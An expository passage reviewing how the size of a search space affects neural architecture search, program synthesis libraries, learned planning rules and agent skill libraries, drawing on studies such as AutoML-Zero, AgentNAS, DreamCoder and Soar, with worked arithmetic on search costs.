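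In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, edits that introduced something new were often the most likely to help. The odds of a higher score were 1.55 times as high for changes to a program's overall design as for other edits, and 3.58 times as high for edits that added an outside software library. But the most common edits by far adjusted numerical constants, and only 104 of more than 10,000 edits added a library. The library figure is also the least certain, because a language model sorted the edits into types, and this was the only type for which its labels failed a check against human judgements.

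## Do larger search spaces give better neural networks?

*Neural architecture search* automates the choice of a neural network's layers and how they connect, which engineers usually make by hand. Researchers have tried it in spaces ranging from a few thousand designs to more than 10²⁰, so it offers plenty of evidence on the effects of search space size. The networks don't design their own successors, so these results are about search in general and not about recursive self-improvement.

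*Neural Architecture Search*, a survey by White, Safari and colleagues (2022), divides such a system into three parts. The search space is its design space, and the search strategy is its search policy. The performance estimation strategy evaluates a chosen network, in the simplest case by training it and measuring its accuracy on held-out data. Evaluation usually takes most of the time, because a single trial can require hours of training.

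### From whole networks to cells

In 2017 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le drew wide attention with a system that designed whole networks. A controller, itself a neural network, wrote out a design one component at a time. The system trained the resulting network, and the controller used that network's accuracy to learn which designs to propose next. The system produced competitive networks for one image task and one language task. White and colleagues report that it used 800 graphics processors (GPUs) for two weeks, while Cassimon, Mercelis and Mets (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning-based Neural Architecture Search*, give the time as 28 days.

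Zoph, Le and others restricted the search space in 2018. Good image networks designed by people tend to repeat the same block many times, so the new system searched only for a small block, or *cell*, and stacked copies of it in a fixed arrangement. Cells found on small images also worked on larger ones when engineers stacked more copies. The restricted space still contained 10³⁵ designs. DARTS, a later and widely used cell space, has 10¹⁸.

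In the same year, Hieu Pham and colleagues let candidate networks share trained weights instead of training each one from scratch. Cassimon and colleagues report that this cut the computation needed for Zoph and Le's approach about a thousandfold, to 8 to 10 GPU-hours. Searching for cells took about as long as searching for whole networks, so the reduction came mainly from less computation per trial rather than a smaller search space.

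Researchers then found that picking cells at random did nearly as well as more sophisticated strategies. As with Bergstra and Bengio's training settings, the best of *k* random designs falls on average in about the top 100/*k*% of the space, however large the space is, so a hundred trials reach about the top 1%. If the top 1% are nearly as good as the very best, a better strategy can't do much better than random picking.

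*Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (Lindauer and Hutter, 2019) cites a study of the DARTS cell space in which better training methods added 3% to accuracy on a standard set of small images, while choosing the best architecture added less than 1%. Cassimon and colleagues ran random search in NAS-Bench-101, a space of 423,624 cells whose accuracies other researchers had already recorded. Random search reached 93.56% accuracy after 100 trials and 93.69% after 300, compared with 94.19% for the best published method in their comparison.

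Random search did well because people had already chosen good components and a good arrangement, so a large share of the possible designs were good. But White and colleagues write that the more of these choices people make, the less likely the search is to find a truly new kind of network. They also report that random search does badly in large, diverse spaces.

### Learning algorithms built from school mathematics

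*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) removed almost all of the human design from the search space. Its system built complete learning algorithms from 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of secondary school, such as adding two numbers, taking a sine or multiplying a matrix by a vector. Each algorithm had one part that set up a small memory, one that made a prediction from an example, and one that then adjusted the memory using the right answer. The operations included no neural-network layers or gradients.

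To measure how rare good algorithms were, the team generated programs at random. To make the test easier, it allowed only the operations that a known solution needs and fixed the program length. Even then, only about 1 random program in 10⁷ did better than ordinary linear regression on data from a linear formula. Good algorithms for such trivial tasks could be as rare as 1 in 10¹². Random search would take about three years to find one at 10,000 programs a second, the team's top speed on one processor core.

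The alternative was evolution, which repeatedly copied and mutated one of the better programs. On the task with odds of 1 in 10⁷, it succeeded five times as often as random search, and its lead grew rapidly as good algorithms became rarer. When the data came from a small neural network instead of a linear formula, random search found nothing, but evolution rediscovered the network. When the same program had to work on 100 such data sets, evolution also produced a program that trained the network by gradient descent.

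Random search has to find a whole solution at once, whereas evolution can build on a partial one that scores slightly better than the other candidates. How often evolution finds an improvement depends on how many are one mutation away from the programs it already has, and that number can be fairly high even if good designs are extremely rare in the space as a whole.

The main experiments lifted the restrictions on length and allowed far more operations. In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved algorithm did better than a two-layer neural network designed by hand. After tuning, the best evolved algorithm classified 84.06% of test images correctly in a simplified two-class task, compared with 82.22% for the hand-designed network. The evolved algorithm added noise to its inputs, rescaled its gradients and combined weights from different stages of training. Researchers already knew these techniques but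 had not included them in the list of operations.

The search generally ran for five days on 10,000 processes, which could get through roughly 10¹³ programs at the speeds the team gives. Many mutations had no effect, as in Langdon's long runs, because they added instructions whose results were never used. The system detected programs that behaved identically and reused their scores, which made the search four times faster. It also deleted instructions twice as often as it inserted them, to keep programs from growing needlessly.

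A two-layer network was also an easy baseline to beat by 2020. The search space could not express convolutions, which most image networks of the time relied on, and evolution had to discover each layer of a deeper network separately. Real and colleagues suggest that adding loops or function calls could make deep networks easier to find. These additions would enlarge the space but might still raise the hit rate, because a short edit could then repeat a layer that already works.

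### Widening and narrowing a space

In an experiment in *Evolving Search Space for Neural Architecture Search* (2020), the first round of a search gave a worse network when it started from a larger space than when it started from a smaller one, even though the larger space contained all of the smaller one. *LISSNAS* (2023) cites other studies in which enlarging the space typically reduced accuracy significantly.

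Enlarging a space can't make its best network worse, so the search itself must have done worse. Weight sharing is one likely reason. Many of these methods train a single large network that contains all the candidates, then judge each candidate using the shared weights. If every layer has 27 options instead of six, the search has more candidates to compare, and each option gets a smaller share of the training, which probably makes its score less reliable.

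Removing options helps only if someone removes the right ones. In *Evolving Search Space*, six operations drawn at random for each layer gave a worse result than either six chosen by people or the full set of 27. Ilija Radosavovic and colleagues, who developed the RegNet family of image networks, used statistics on sampled networks to narrow a search space in stages. They kept a restriction if random networks from the smaller space were at least as good as those from the larger one.

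A system can also learn which parts of a search space to leave out. *AutoSpace* (2021) describes one that evolves a promising space and then searches it. It found a better network than either evolution in the full space or a search in a human-designed space. *Breaking the Curse of Space Explosion* (2020) proposes splitting the search into simpler problems and solving them in turn, which resembles NEAT's strategy of starting small.

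In 2024, by contrast, Linus Ericsson and colleagues introduced einspace, a very wide search space in which a grammar combines fundamental operations into networks. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) compares its results with those of six conventional methods on seven unusual classification tasks. The best version of einspace beat the best conventional method on two of them, with an error of 2.08% instead of 7.57% on a task called Language, and 46% instead of 51% on identifying the author of a text. It did worse on the other five, and much worse on CIFARTile, which uses tiled images, with an error of 37% instead of 8%. So the wide space contained some better networks, but the search often failed to find networks as good as those in the narrow spaces.

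The starting point made a large difference. On CIFARTile, 1,000 random trials in einspace reached an error of 69%, compared with about 75% for guessing among the four classes. Evolution that started from a standard network reached 39% in 500 trials.

### Search cost and the size of the space

Cassimon and colleagues argue that search can scale well if the system learns how to search. They trained an agent to improve any given cell by making one change at a time. Training took 10 million steps in NAS-Bench-101 and 15 million in the DARTS space, an increase of 50% for a space more than two trillion times as large.

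These numbers are poor evidence of how much more computation a larger space requires. In the smaller space, the agent took about 24 steps for every design that exists, so looking up all 423,624 scores would have taken far less computation. The team also set the number of training steps, and nobody tested how few would have been enough. Training time rose about fivefold, from 93 to 486 hours, mostly because each score in the larger space took longer to compute.

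The scores in the larger space came from a statistical model, not from training 15 million networks. Lindauer and Hutter report that the model's developers based it on about 60,000 trained networks. The agent learned to find designs with high predicted scores, and those predictions may well follow simpler patterns than the accuracies of 10¹⁸ real networks.

The trained agent's performance is better evidence that learning helps in a large space. The main comparison was with local search, which tests a design's neighbours and moves to the best one. Local search overtook the agent after 75 to 100 trials in the smaller space, but only after about 400 in the larger one. After 1,000 trials in the larger space, local search had reached 94.95%, the agent 94.91% and random search 94.43%. In the smaller space, however, an agent that could choose among 100 possible changes at each step learned slightly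 less well than one that could choose among 25 or 50.

### A language model that builds a smaller space

Language models can write the code for a network directly, so they don't need a list of components. *Structuring Open-Ended NAS* (2026) points out that this lets a system design new blocks as well as arrange existing ones. But Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent*, say that current models struggle to produce complex networks that run and tend to favour a few patterns from their training data.

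Jeong and colleagues' system, AgentNAS, uses a language model both to explore the open space and to mark out a smaller one within it:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposes networks together with training settings, up to eight at a time. The system trains each one briefly, and the model studies the results before proposing more. After at most 160 trials, the system fully trains the eight best networks and keeps one as the seed.
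2. The model divides the seed into as many as 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each. Most slots hold a whole module, such as one stage of the network. Others sit between modules and do nothing unless the search fills them.
3. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm spends at most 160 more trials looking for the best combination.

In an early experiment, the team gave every operation its own slot, which allowed up to 10⁹⁰ configurations. Twenty slots with eight alternatives each allow about 10¹⁸. The modules also keep parts that have to work together in the same slot, so the search is less likely to separate them.

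AgentNAS achieved the best result on 11 of 17 tasks, which included recognising images, tagging sounds and predicting the results of chess games. The language model's seed was already better than every published rival on ten of them. The bounded search then improved the seed on 15 tasks, but most of these were single runs. The team repeated six tasks ten times each, with these average errors:

| Task | Seed | After bounded search | Statistically significant improvement |
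|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical | 47.4% | 45.2% | yes |
| Chesseract | 36.6% | 34.6% | yes |
| CIFARTile | 10.3% | 9.1% | yes |
| NinaPro | 8.1% | 8.2% | no |
| Language | 1.6% | 2.1% | no |
| Darcy Flow | 0.57% | 0.66% | no |

The main run was lucky on Spherical, where the error fell by 6.4 points, compared with an average of 2.2 over ten runs. On NinaPro and Language, the bounded search typically improved the score it used to select networks but not the test error, which is the pattern the winner's curse produces.

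To test whether more proposals from the language model would have worked just as well, the team let three models continue, 160 trials at a time, for as long as their scores kept improving. The designs improved quickly and then levelled off. For several combinations of task and model, switching to the bounded search at that point gave a better network than using the same number of trials for further proposals. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the model generates each proposal almost as a fresh sample, while evolution systematically recombines modules that already work.

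Within the slots, random search did about as well as evolution, with each ahead on three of the six tasks. The language model had built a space dense with good designs, as people had done for cells. On CIFARTile, 160 random trials in this space gave an error of 11%, compared with 69% after 1,000 in einspace. But the slots surround a seed that had taken up to 160 trials to find. A fairer comparison starts both searches from the same standard network. There, 160 trials in the slots did much better than 500 in einspace on two tasks and slightly worse on three.

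A search space can also leave out the change that would improve the network. For Darcy Flow, a problem in fluid dynamics, every alternative that Sonnet wrote for the most important layers kept the same central operation, so the search could not replace it. Claude Opus 4.6 included a different operation, and the search adopted it and improved the network. Weaker models sometimes wrote defective alternatives, which made the search worse or prevented it from starting.

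### Counting discoveries

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) claim in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* that more computing power reliably brings more discoveries. In their system, ASI-Arch, language models propose, program and analyse new forms of linear attention, which needs less computation than the mechanism most language models use to relate words to one another. The models are not limited to a fixed list of components.

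The system ran 1,773 experiments on small models, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet, a human-designed architecture. The team tested about 150 of these in larger models and counted 105 as state of the art. The number of state-of-the-art designs rose almost linearly as the experiments went on, and the team saw "no saturation in sight".

The straight line plots the number of designs that passed a fixed standard, whether or not they beat the best one so far, so it doesn't show that improvements kept coming at the same rate. A search that found an excellent design early and then produced slight variations of it could give the same line. ASI-Arch's score for its 50 best designs rose steeply over the first 400 experiments and more slowly after about 900. Xu and colleagues attribute the slowdown to their scoring formula, which compresses large gains, and report that the underlying measurements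 kept improving. Those improvements could still have become smaller over time.

The final gains were small. The team trained five designs at 1.3 billion parameters, and the best beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.97 points across 14 accuracy tests. Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison, beat DeltaNet by 0.34 points. The five designs averaged 0.77 points above DeltaNet on tests that the search had used, but 0.29 points above it on new ones.

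Most of the ideas were also familiar. Across all the designs, a language model traced about half of the components to published papers and 38% to the system's earlier experiments, and classed 10% as original. In the 105 successful designs, it classed only 7% of the components as original. The system could in principle go well beyond known designs, but it mostly stayed close to them and got better results when it did.

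The process around the language model made a large difference. Xu and colleagues later gave ASI-Arch and OpenEvolve, a general-purpose evolutionary coding system, the same language model and 120 attempts each. ASI-Arch produced a valid, tested design in 37% of attempts, compared with 8% for OpenEvolve. ASI-Arch's best design had 6.4% lower training error than DeltaNet, while OpenEvolve's best was 0.9% lower.

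### Widening the space after a plateau

In AgentNAS, narrowing the search space helped once the language model's progress had levelled off. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes an agent that ran about 100 experiments over ten weeks on an unusual type of image network, keeping a change only if it beat the best version so far. Its progress also levelled off, but resumed when the space of permitted changes widened.

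Adding a standard component in the first experiment raised accuracy by 21 points, about four-fifths of the total gain on the first benchmark. Four of the first six changes helped, as did five of the next seven. Only six of the following 29 experiments improved accuracy, by an average of 0.17 points each. Until then, the agent had almost always adjusted settings. The researchers then gave it access to published papers and explicitly allowed it to change the code, and about three-quarters of its next experiments changed the code. The share of experiments that improved accuracy rose from 21% to 38%, and the average gain per improvement rose to 0.19 points. This doubled the average gain per experiment from about 0.035 to 0.07 points.

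One would expect this if the agent had used up most of the good changes to its settings while many changes to the code remained untried. But it was a single run, and the researchers altered several things at once. They also required the agent to base its proposals on published work, which may have helped it choose better changes as well as giving it more to choose from.

Progress slowed again even in the wider space. On ImageNet, a much harder benchmark, only two of the last 18 experiments improved the result, and accuracy rose by 0.26 points. Safdar and Saadeldin partly blame the rule of keeping only immediate improvements, which rewards small, safe changes. In its notes, the agent called for a "fundamentally different operator family", but it usually then tried another variation on its best design.

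## Do more building blocks help a program synthesiser?

A *program synthesiser* searches for a program that meets a specification, such as a few example inputs and the outputs they should produce. It assembles candidates from *primitives*, the basic operations of its language. AutoML-Zero worked this way. Adding a function that only combines existing primitives makes some programs shorter, as the symbol locator did for the coding agent. But it also gives the search one more option at every step.

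### Shorter programs, more choices

With *b* primitives, there are about *b*^*n* programs of *n* steps. The count is rough because some programs won't run and others duplicate each other. If a synthesiser has 20 primitives and the solution takes 10 steps, there are 20¹⁰ candidates of that length, or about 10¹³.

Suppose a program synthesiser has 20 building blocks and the solution takes 10 steps. There are 20¹⁰ candidates of that length, or about 10¹³. If the synthesiser gains five more building blocks, one of which replaces five consecutive steps in the solution, the solution shrinks to six steps. There are 25⁶ candidates of that length, or about 2.4 × 10⁸, which is roughly 42,000 times fewer. If the solution can't use any of the five new building blocks, it still takes 10 steps, and the number of candidates rises to 25¹⁰, or about 10¹⁴.

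If *k* new routines shorten the solution from *n* steps to *m*, the old and new searches are the same size when (*b* + *k*)^*m* = *b*^*n*, which gives

*k* = *b*^(*n*/*m*) − *b*.

For 20 primitives and a ten-step solution, the break-even points are:

| Steps after adding routines | Most routines the system can add without enlarging the search |
|---|---|
| 9 | 7 |
| 8 | 22 |
| 6 | 127 |
| 5 | 380 |

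A library of over a hundred routines can therefore reduce the number of candidates the synthesiser has to try on a problem that it shortens a lot. But a library is used on many problems, and each ten-step problem that the five routines don't help takes nine times as many candidates. If the routines shorten the other problems to six steps, they have to help roughly nine problems in ten before the average number of candidates per problem falls. They can increase the number of problems solved even if they help fewer than that. If the synthesiser gives up after a billion candidates, it has almost no chance of solving any of these problems without the routines, and with them it solves every problem they shorten.

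A search policy can avoid most of the extra trials caused by routines that seldom help if it seldom tries them. Suppose the synthesiser samples programs at random, and at each step picks an old primitive 99% of the time and one of the five new routines 1% of the time. A ten-step solution made of old primitives then takes about 11% more trials than before. A six-step solution that uses one new routine takes about 1.7 billion trials, which is 6,000 times fewer than 10¹³.

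### Rules that slowed planners down

In the 1980s, AI researchers built planning programs that learned from the problems they solved, and some of these became slower as they learned. The programs learned *macros*, among other things, which package a sequence of actions as a single action. Finkelstein and Markovitch warn in *A Selective Macro-learning Algorithm and its Application to the NxN Sliding-Tile Puzzle* that macros add options at every step and can make a problem solver much less efficient, so a program has to select which ones to keep.

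Other programs learned *control rules*, which tell a planner which options to choose, prefer or skip. Zito-Wolf (1991) points out in *Book Review* that the two complement each other, because macros make a search shallower and control rules make it narrower. In the earlier example, a rule that always rejects one of the 20 options cuts the number of candidates by 40%, from 20¹⁰ to 19¹⁰. But the planner has to check at every step whether the rule applies. If checking lengthens each step by more than about two-thirds, the rule slows the planner down.

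Researchers named this the *utility problem*. *Acquiring effective search control rules*, on a planner called PRODIGY, gives the condition for a rule to be worth keeping: the total benefit of applying it must exceed the total cost of testing whether it applies. Steven Minton, who developed PRODIGY's learning component, turned this into a measure:

**utility = (average saving when the rule applies × share of checks on which it applies) − average cost of a check**

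For example, a rule that saves 100 milliseconds but applies on only one check in 50 saves 2 milliseconds per check on average. If each check takes 3 milliseconds, the rule slows the planner down.

PRODIGY worked out why a choice had failed or succeeded and wrote a rule from the explanation. It simplified the rule to make it quicker to check, monitored it in use, and discarded it if checking it took more time than it saved. Only about 20% of the rules survived. Minton tested the planner on several hundred problems in three domains: stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling jobs. According to Zito-Wolf, the surviving rules made the planner two to three times as fast, nearly matching the speedup from handwritten rules. They also did better than macros in two of the three domains. Simplifying the rules and discarding bad ones were both critical to this result. Minton had also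 arranged the training problems in order of difficulty, because complex problems tended to produce rules too specific to be useful.

Gratch and DeJong (1992) note in *COMPOSER* that PRODIGY's filter could leave a planner up to ten times slower than one that had learned nothing. They blame this on PRODIGY estimating a rule's savings from a single example and assuming that rules didn't affect one another. Their system, COMPOSER, recorded what each candidate rule would have saved without applying it, and adopted a rule only when a statistical test indicated a benefit with about 90% confidence. After adopting a rule, it discarded its statistics on the remaining candidates, because a rule's value depends on the rules already in use.

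With 100 training problems in each of three domains, COMPOSER produced faster planners than the four rival methods did. In one domain it did this by adopting no rules. One rival used a stricter test, with a stronger guarantee against bad rules, and adopted no rules in any domain within 100 problems.

### Making learned rules cheap

A planner can slow down because individual rules are slow to check or because it has too many rules that are each quick to check. Robert Doorenbos studied the second cause in Soar, a problem-solving program that turns each sub-problem it solves into an if-then rule.

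Doorenbos, Tambe and Newell (1992) had a Soar system work out how to send messages to the right people in an organisation. It started with 1,819 rules and learned another 10,112 over 200 problems. The time per decision rose from 1.28 seconds to about 1.75, for reasons the team couldn't identify, although the amount of matching per decision, measured by counting partly matched rules, did not rise. When the system was tested at various stages on a separate set of ten problems, the number of decisions it needed fell steeply at first and then more gradually, so later rules still helped, but less than early ones.

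Matching slowed severely in larger systems. Doorenbos (1995), in *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems*, studied seven Soar systems that each learned at least 100,000 rules. They all used Rete, which stores partial matches to avoid recomputing them, yet matching time still rose in proportion to the number of rules. Much of the work was comparing a new fact with an empty list of partial matches, or a new partial match with an empty list of facts, neither of which can produce a match. Doorenbos changed Rete to skip these comparisons until the empty list had entries. With 100,000 rules, the new matcher was about a hundred times as fast as the original.

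The faster matcher changed what learning did to the speed of the whole system. The table gives the speed on test problems after learning, where 1 means no change, 2 means twice as fast and 0.5 means half as fast:

| System | Ordinary Rete | Improved Rete |
|---|---|---|
| Assembler | 0.49 | 4.33 |
| Dispatcher | 0.72 | 3.40 |
| Merle | 0.09 | 1.54 |
| Sched | 0.06 | 1.29 |
| SCA-Fixed | 0.02 | 0.83 |
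| SCA-Random | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| Radar | 0.03 | 0.21 |

With ordinary Rete, all seven systems became slower, five of them by a factor of more than ten. With the improved version, the first four became faster. The other three still became modestly slower, but this mattered less because they learned in order to classify more accurately. The learned rules did not have to change, so the enlargement had done harm mainly because of how the systems looked up what they had learned.

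How the rules overlapped also mattered more than how many there were. SCA-Fixed and SCA-Random learned the same kinds of rules, but SCA-Fixed always used the same features of an example, while SCA-Random used a different random selection each time. Each fact in SCA-Random therefore partly matched many more rules, and SCA-Random's matching time kept rising in proportion to the number of rules even after the improvement.

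Kim and Rosenbloom's *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* cites Doorenbos's work as showing that a system can learn over a million rules while the time spent matching them grows more slowly than the number of rules. The paper addresses the other cause of slowdown, in which a single learned rule takes longer to match than the problem solving it replaces. This happens because learning discards information about how the problem was solved. The original search follows a few promising paths and solves separate parts of the problem separately. An ordinary learned rule reduces this to one list of conditions, so the matcher may try a huge number of combinations that the search never considered.

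In an earlier paper, Kim and Rosenbloom measured the effect on a task of finding three-step paths through a grid. A problem took 0.46 seconds on average without learning, 1.42 seconds with ordinary rules, and 0.34 seconds with rules that kept the structure of the original solution. One ordinary rule had up to 2,916 partial matches at a single condition, while the structured version never had more than four. When the task was to fill in a magic square, the ordinary rules ran out of memory during the first sub-problem. Structured rules cut the average time per sub-problem from 4.51 seconds to 0.50.

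Kim and Rosenbloom proved that using a rule of the improved kind never takes more computation than the problem solving it replaces. However, these rules keep more detail about the original search, so each may apply to fewer new problems and a system may need more of them. The bound also covers only the computation needed to use a rule when it fits the situation, so a rule can satisfy the bound and still be useless because it never applies.

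### Libraries that compress past solutions

More recent synthesisers choose routines by finding patterns that recur in programs they have already written. Suppose a five-step pattern appears in eight solutions. Writing it out each time takes 40 steps, whereas defining it once and calling it eight times takes 13. If the pattern appears only once, defining and calling it takes six steps instead of five. A system that adds a routine only when doing so reduces the combined length of the library and the solutions will therefore tend to leave out patterns that appear only once.

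DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues introduced in 2020, combines this idea with a learned search policy. It repeats three phases:

1. It searches for programs that solve a set of tasks, trying first the ones that its policy considers likely.
2. It looks for routines that compress the solutions, and adds them to its library. To find hidden patterns, it also considers different ways of writing the same program.
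3. It trains a neural network to predict which routines a task needs, using both its past solutions and random programs written with the new library.

New routines can call earlier ones, so the savings build up. In one run, DreamCoder learned a routine for filtering a list, used it to write one that finds the largest number, used that to write one that finds the *n*th largest, and then sorted lists with a short program built on all three. Written out in the original primitives, the sorting program takes 32 function calls, and the researchers estimated that a blind search would need more than 10⁷² years to find it. DreamCoder found the short version in under ten minutes.

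On a set of text-editing problems, DreamCoder solved 3.7% within ten minutes before learning and 79.6% afterwards. This gain reflects both the library and the neural network. In every domain Ellis and colleagues compared, the full system solved more new tasks than versions missing either one. Runs with deeper libraries, meaning more layers of routines that call other routines, also tended to solve more tasks, with a correlation of 0.79. At a given depth, versions with the neural network did better than versions without it. The correlation alone can't show that depth caused the improvement, because a run that solves more tasks also has more solutions to build a deep library from.

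The network also helped to produce deeper libraries. With a better network, the system finds more solutions, discovers more patterns in them, and turns those patterns into routines that let it solve harder problems. This is one of the clearer examples of a system whose added parts help it to add more, although people supplied the learning procedure, which never changed.

Finding the routines can take a lot of computation, since there are many ways to divide up a collection of programs. In 2023, Matthew Bowers and colleagues introduced Stitch, which searches for useful patterns directly and rules out whole groups of them early. It was 1,000 to 10,000 times as fast as DreamCoder's method and used about a hundredth of the memory, while compressing programs about as well or better. Stitch doesn't change the synthesiser's hit rate, but it allows more rounds of library building with the same resources.

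AbstractBeam, from Janis Zenkner and colleagues in 2024, adds library learning to a synthesiser called LambdaBeam, which means adding recurring patterns to the language it writes programs in. LambdaBeam builds small programs, runs them, and uses the results to decide which ones to combine, but it assembles every solution from scratch. With the library, it solved significantly more tasks that involve manipulating lists of whole numbers, so a library can help even when a synthesiser's guidance on what to combine is already good.

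LILO, which Gabriel Grand and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a language model to write programs and Stitch to turn recurring patterns in them into new routines. Stitch gives these routines meaningless names, and the language model used them poorly until it had also written a readable name and description for each one. With the names and descriptions added, LILO solved more tasks than DreamCoder in the domains tested. They improved the search policy without changing what the routines could do, because the language model relies on that text when it chooses routines.

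Other systems skip the compression step and have a language model write routines for reuse. Ian Berlot-Attwell, Frank Rudzicz and Xujie Si examined two of them in 2024. LEGO-Prover stores lemmas for proving theorems, and TroVE stores Python functions for answering questions. Both systems hardly ever reused what they had stored when working on mathematical problems. Further experiments suggested that most of their gains came from correcting mistakes and from generating several answers and picking the most common one.

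In a 2025 follow-up, the three researchers examined LEGO-Prover more closely. They found no sign that it reused its lemmas directly, and evidence that it didn't adapt them for new proofs either. Once both methods had the same amount of computation, LEGO-Prover no longer did better than prompting the model repeatedly. Researchers who compare a system with and without its library, but ignore the extra computation used to build the library, can therefore mistake the effect of more trials for a benefit of the library.

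Whether a system reuses routines also depends on its tasks. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays the video game Minecraft, writes programs for actions such as making a tool and adds them to a library once it has checked that they work. Without this library, its progress tended to level off in the later stages. Goals in Minecraft build on one another. For example, a player needs a stone pickaxe to mine the iron for an iron pickaxe. Competition mathematics problems usually need different lemmas, so a lemma from one proof is less likely to help with the next.

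### Skills and tools for agents

Many agents now use *skills*, which are files of instructions, often with scripts, for jobs such as filling in a form or analysing a spreadsheet. In the design that Anthropic introduced in 2025, an agent first sees only each skill's name and a short description, and opens the full file if it judges the skill relevant. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) cites a count of public skills that rose from 2,179 on 16 January 2026 to 40,285 on 5 February.

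A skill can shorten an agent's work as a macro shortens a plan, but the agent also has to consider the skill's description when it doesn't apply. *Lost in Implicit Routing* measures the effect of this by changing only the number of irrelevant skills in the library. Agents opened the skills they needed less often as that number grew. The longer prompt explained only part of the drop. The content of the irrelevant descriptions also interfered, and so did having to choose skills while working on the task. When asked only to choose skills, the same models still picked out 73.9% of the right ones from the full library.

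*Skill-Use* (2026) finds a similar pattern in working agents. With ten or more skills available, nearly all the lost performance came from runs in which the agent used no skill. Agents chose a wrong skill in only a few per cent of runs, mostly one with a broad description, such as "software-architecture". An agent that ignores its library loses the library's benefit but still has its basic abilities, so a large library may harm it less than extra primitives harm a blind synthesiser.

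By contrast, *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) traces most of the decline in a model's accuracy at selecting skills to skills that are easy to confuse. It also estimates the library size beyond which selection becomes unreliable. The two results are compatible if agents at work fail mostly because they don't look for a skill, while models that must pick one fail mostly because they confuse similar skills. In both cases, a hundred clearly different skills should be easier to handle than a hundred variations on a few, much as SCA-Fixed could handle more rules than SCA-Random.

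The obvious remedy is to select a few relevant items before the agent starts work. In 2025 Tiantian Gan and Qiyao Sun tested this on a large collection of tools. When the model was given every tool description, it picked the right tool 13.6% of the time. When a search step first narrowed the collection to the most relevant tools, it did so 43.1% of the time, with less than half as much input text. The model was still wrong more than half the time. And as Zhang and colleagues found with keyword matching, a poor selection can be worse than none, because the model can't pick a tool that was left out. Doorenbos's matcher avoided this problem because it skipped only comparisons that could not succeed.

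Agents that write their own skills must also decide which ones to keep. SkillsBench, a benchmark from early 2026, compares skills written by people with skills that models wrote for themselves before starting a task. The human-written skills raised the average success rate by 16.2 percentage points, though they made results worse on some tasks. The self-written skills brought no improvement on average. The models could follow good instructions but could not reliably write them before trying the task.

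Agents do better when they write skills from experience and test them. In 2025, Zora Zhiruo Wang and colleagues had an agent turn successful sequences of clicks and keystrokes on websites into small programs. The agent added a program to its library only after using it to complete the task again. On a benchmark of web tasks, it succeeded 23.5% more often than an agent without skills, and 11.3% more often than one that stored its skills as written advice. It also needed 10.7 to 15.3% fewer steps than the other two agents, because one call to a program could replace several clicks. The trade between width and depth therefore favoured the agent, though the reduction in steps was far smaller than the fall from ten to six in the earlier example.

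A skill that passes a test may never be needed again. Minton's measure could help decide which skills to keep, since an agent can record how often it uses each one, how much work that saves and how much text it has to read to consider it. If each description takes 100 tokens, a library of 1,000 skills adds 100,000 tokens to every task unless something filters them first. The agent in the *CUAWright* tests, for instance, could have dropped most of the files it created from its list of options with little loss, because it never ran them a second time. Skills for rare but difficult jobs are harder to judge, because they can save hours of work but look useless in the records until they are needed.

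## Can learning how to search keep pace with a growing space?

DreamCoder did well partly because a neural network learned which routines each task needed. If a system's search policy improves fast enough, the hit rate can stay level or rise even as good designs become rarer in the space.

We can measure this by a policy's *lift*, which is its hit rate divided by the hit rate of blind search in the same space. In the earlier example with a billion designs, the guided policy had a lift of 1,000. If new parts make improvements ten times rarer, the lift has to grow tenfold to keep the hit rate the same.

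### A loop around the search

*Meta-learning* uses machine learning to improve a learning or search procedure. The 2020 paper *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* describes it as an *inner loop* that works on particular problems and an *outer loop* that uses the results to learn which procedures work best. For example, the inner loop may train a neural network while the outer loop adjusts the rule used to train it.

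Each outer step takes a lot of compute because judging a single change to the rule requires many inner runs. If training a network takes 10,000 steps, and the outer loop tries each change on 20,000 tasks to check that it helps in general, then one change requires 200 million training steps. Stopping the inner runs early uses less compute, but it favours rules that start well and go wrong later.

A system can make up for the work of learning a search policy by reusing it. If learning the policy takes as much work as 1,000 searches, and the policy reduces the work of each later search by 10%, the system breaks even after 10,000 searches. If the space changes so much that the policy stops working before then, learning it will have taken more work than it saved.

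### No free lunch

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search policies do equally well on average over all possible problems. Suppose there are finitely many designs and finitely many possible scores, and a problem *f* gives each design a score. A search algorithm *a* never tests the same design twice, and it may use the scores so far to choose the next design. Let *d* be any sequence of scores that it could see in *m* trials. The theorem states that for any two algorithms *a*₁ and *a*₂,

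Σ *P*(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ *P*(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂),

where each sum runs over every possible *f*.

With three designs that each pass or fail, there are eight possible problems. Any search finds a passing design on its first trial in four of them, on its second in two and on its third in one. In the remaining problem, no design passes. Using the first result to choose the second trial makes no difference, because when all eight problems count equally, one design's result gives no information about the others.

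Almost all of the problems in this average have no pattern to learn. With 20 on/off settings there are 1,048,576 designs, and 2^1,048,576 ways to sort them into passes and failures. Programs of up to 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes, can produce fewer than one in 2^948,575 of these sortings. Many real tests are about that short, so the problems they define are a tiny and unusually regular subset, on which one policy can easily beat another.

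The theorem still implies that when a system enlarges its space, a policy learned in the old space has an advantage in the new region only if the scores there follow similar patterns.

### Learned optimisers

An *optimiser* is the rule that turns gradients into changes to a network's parameters. Adam, for example, is a fixed formula that people designed. A *learned optimiser* replaces the formula with a small neural network, and an outer loop adjusts that network to reduce the final error of the models it trains.

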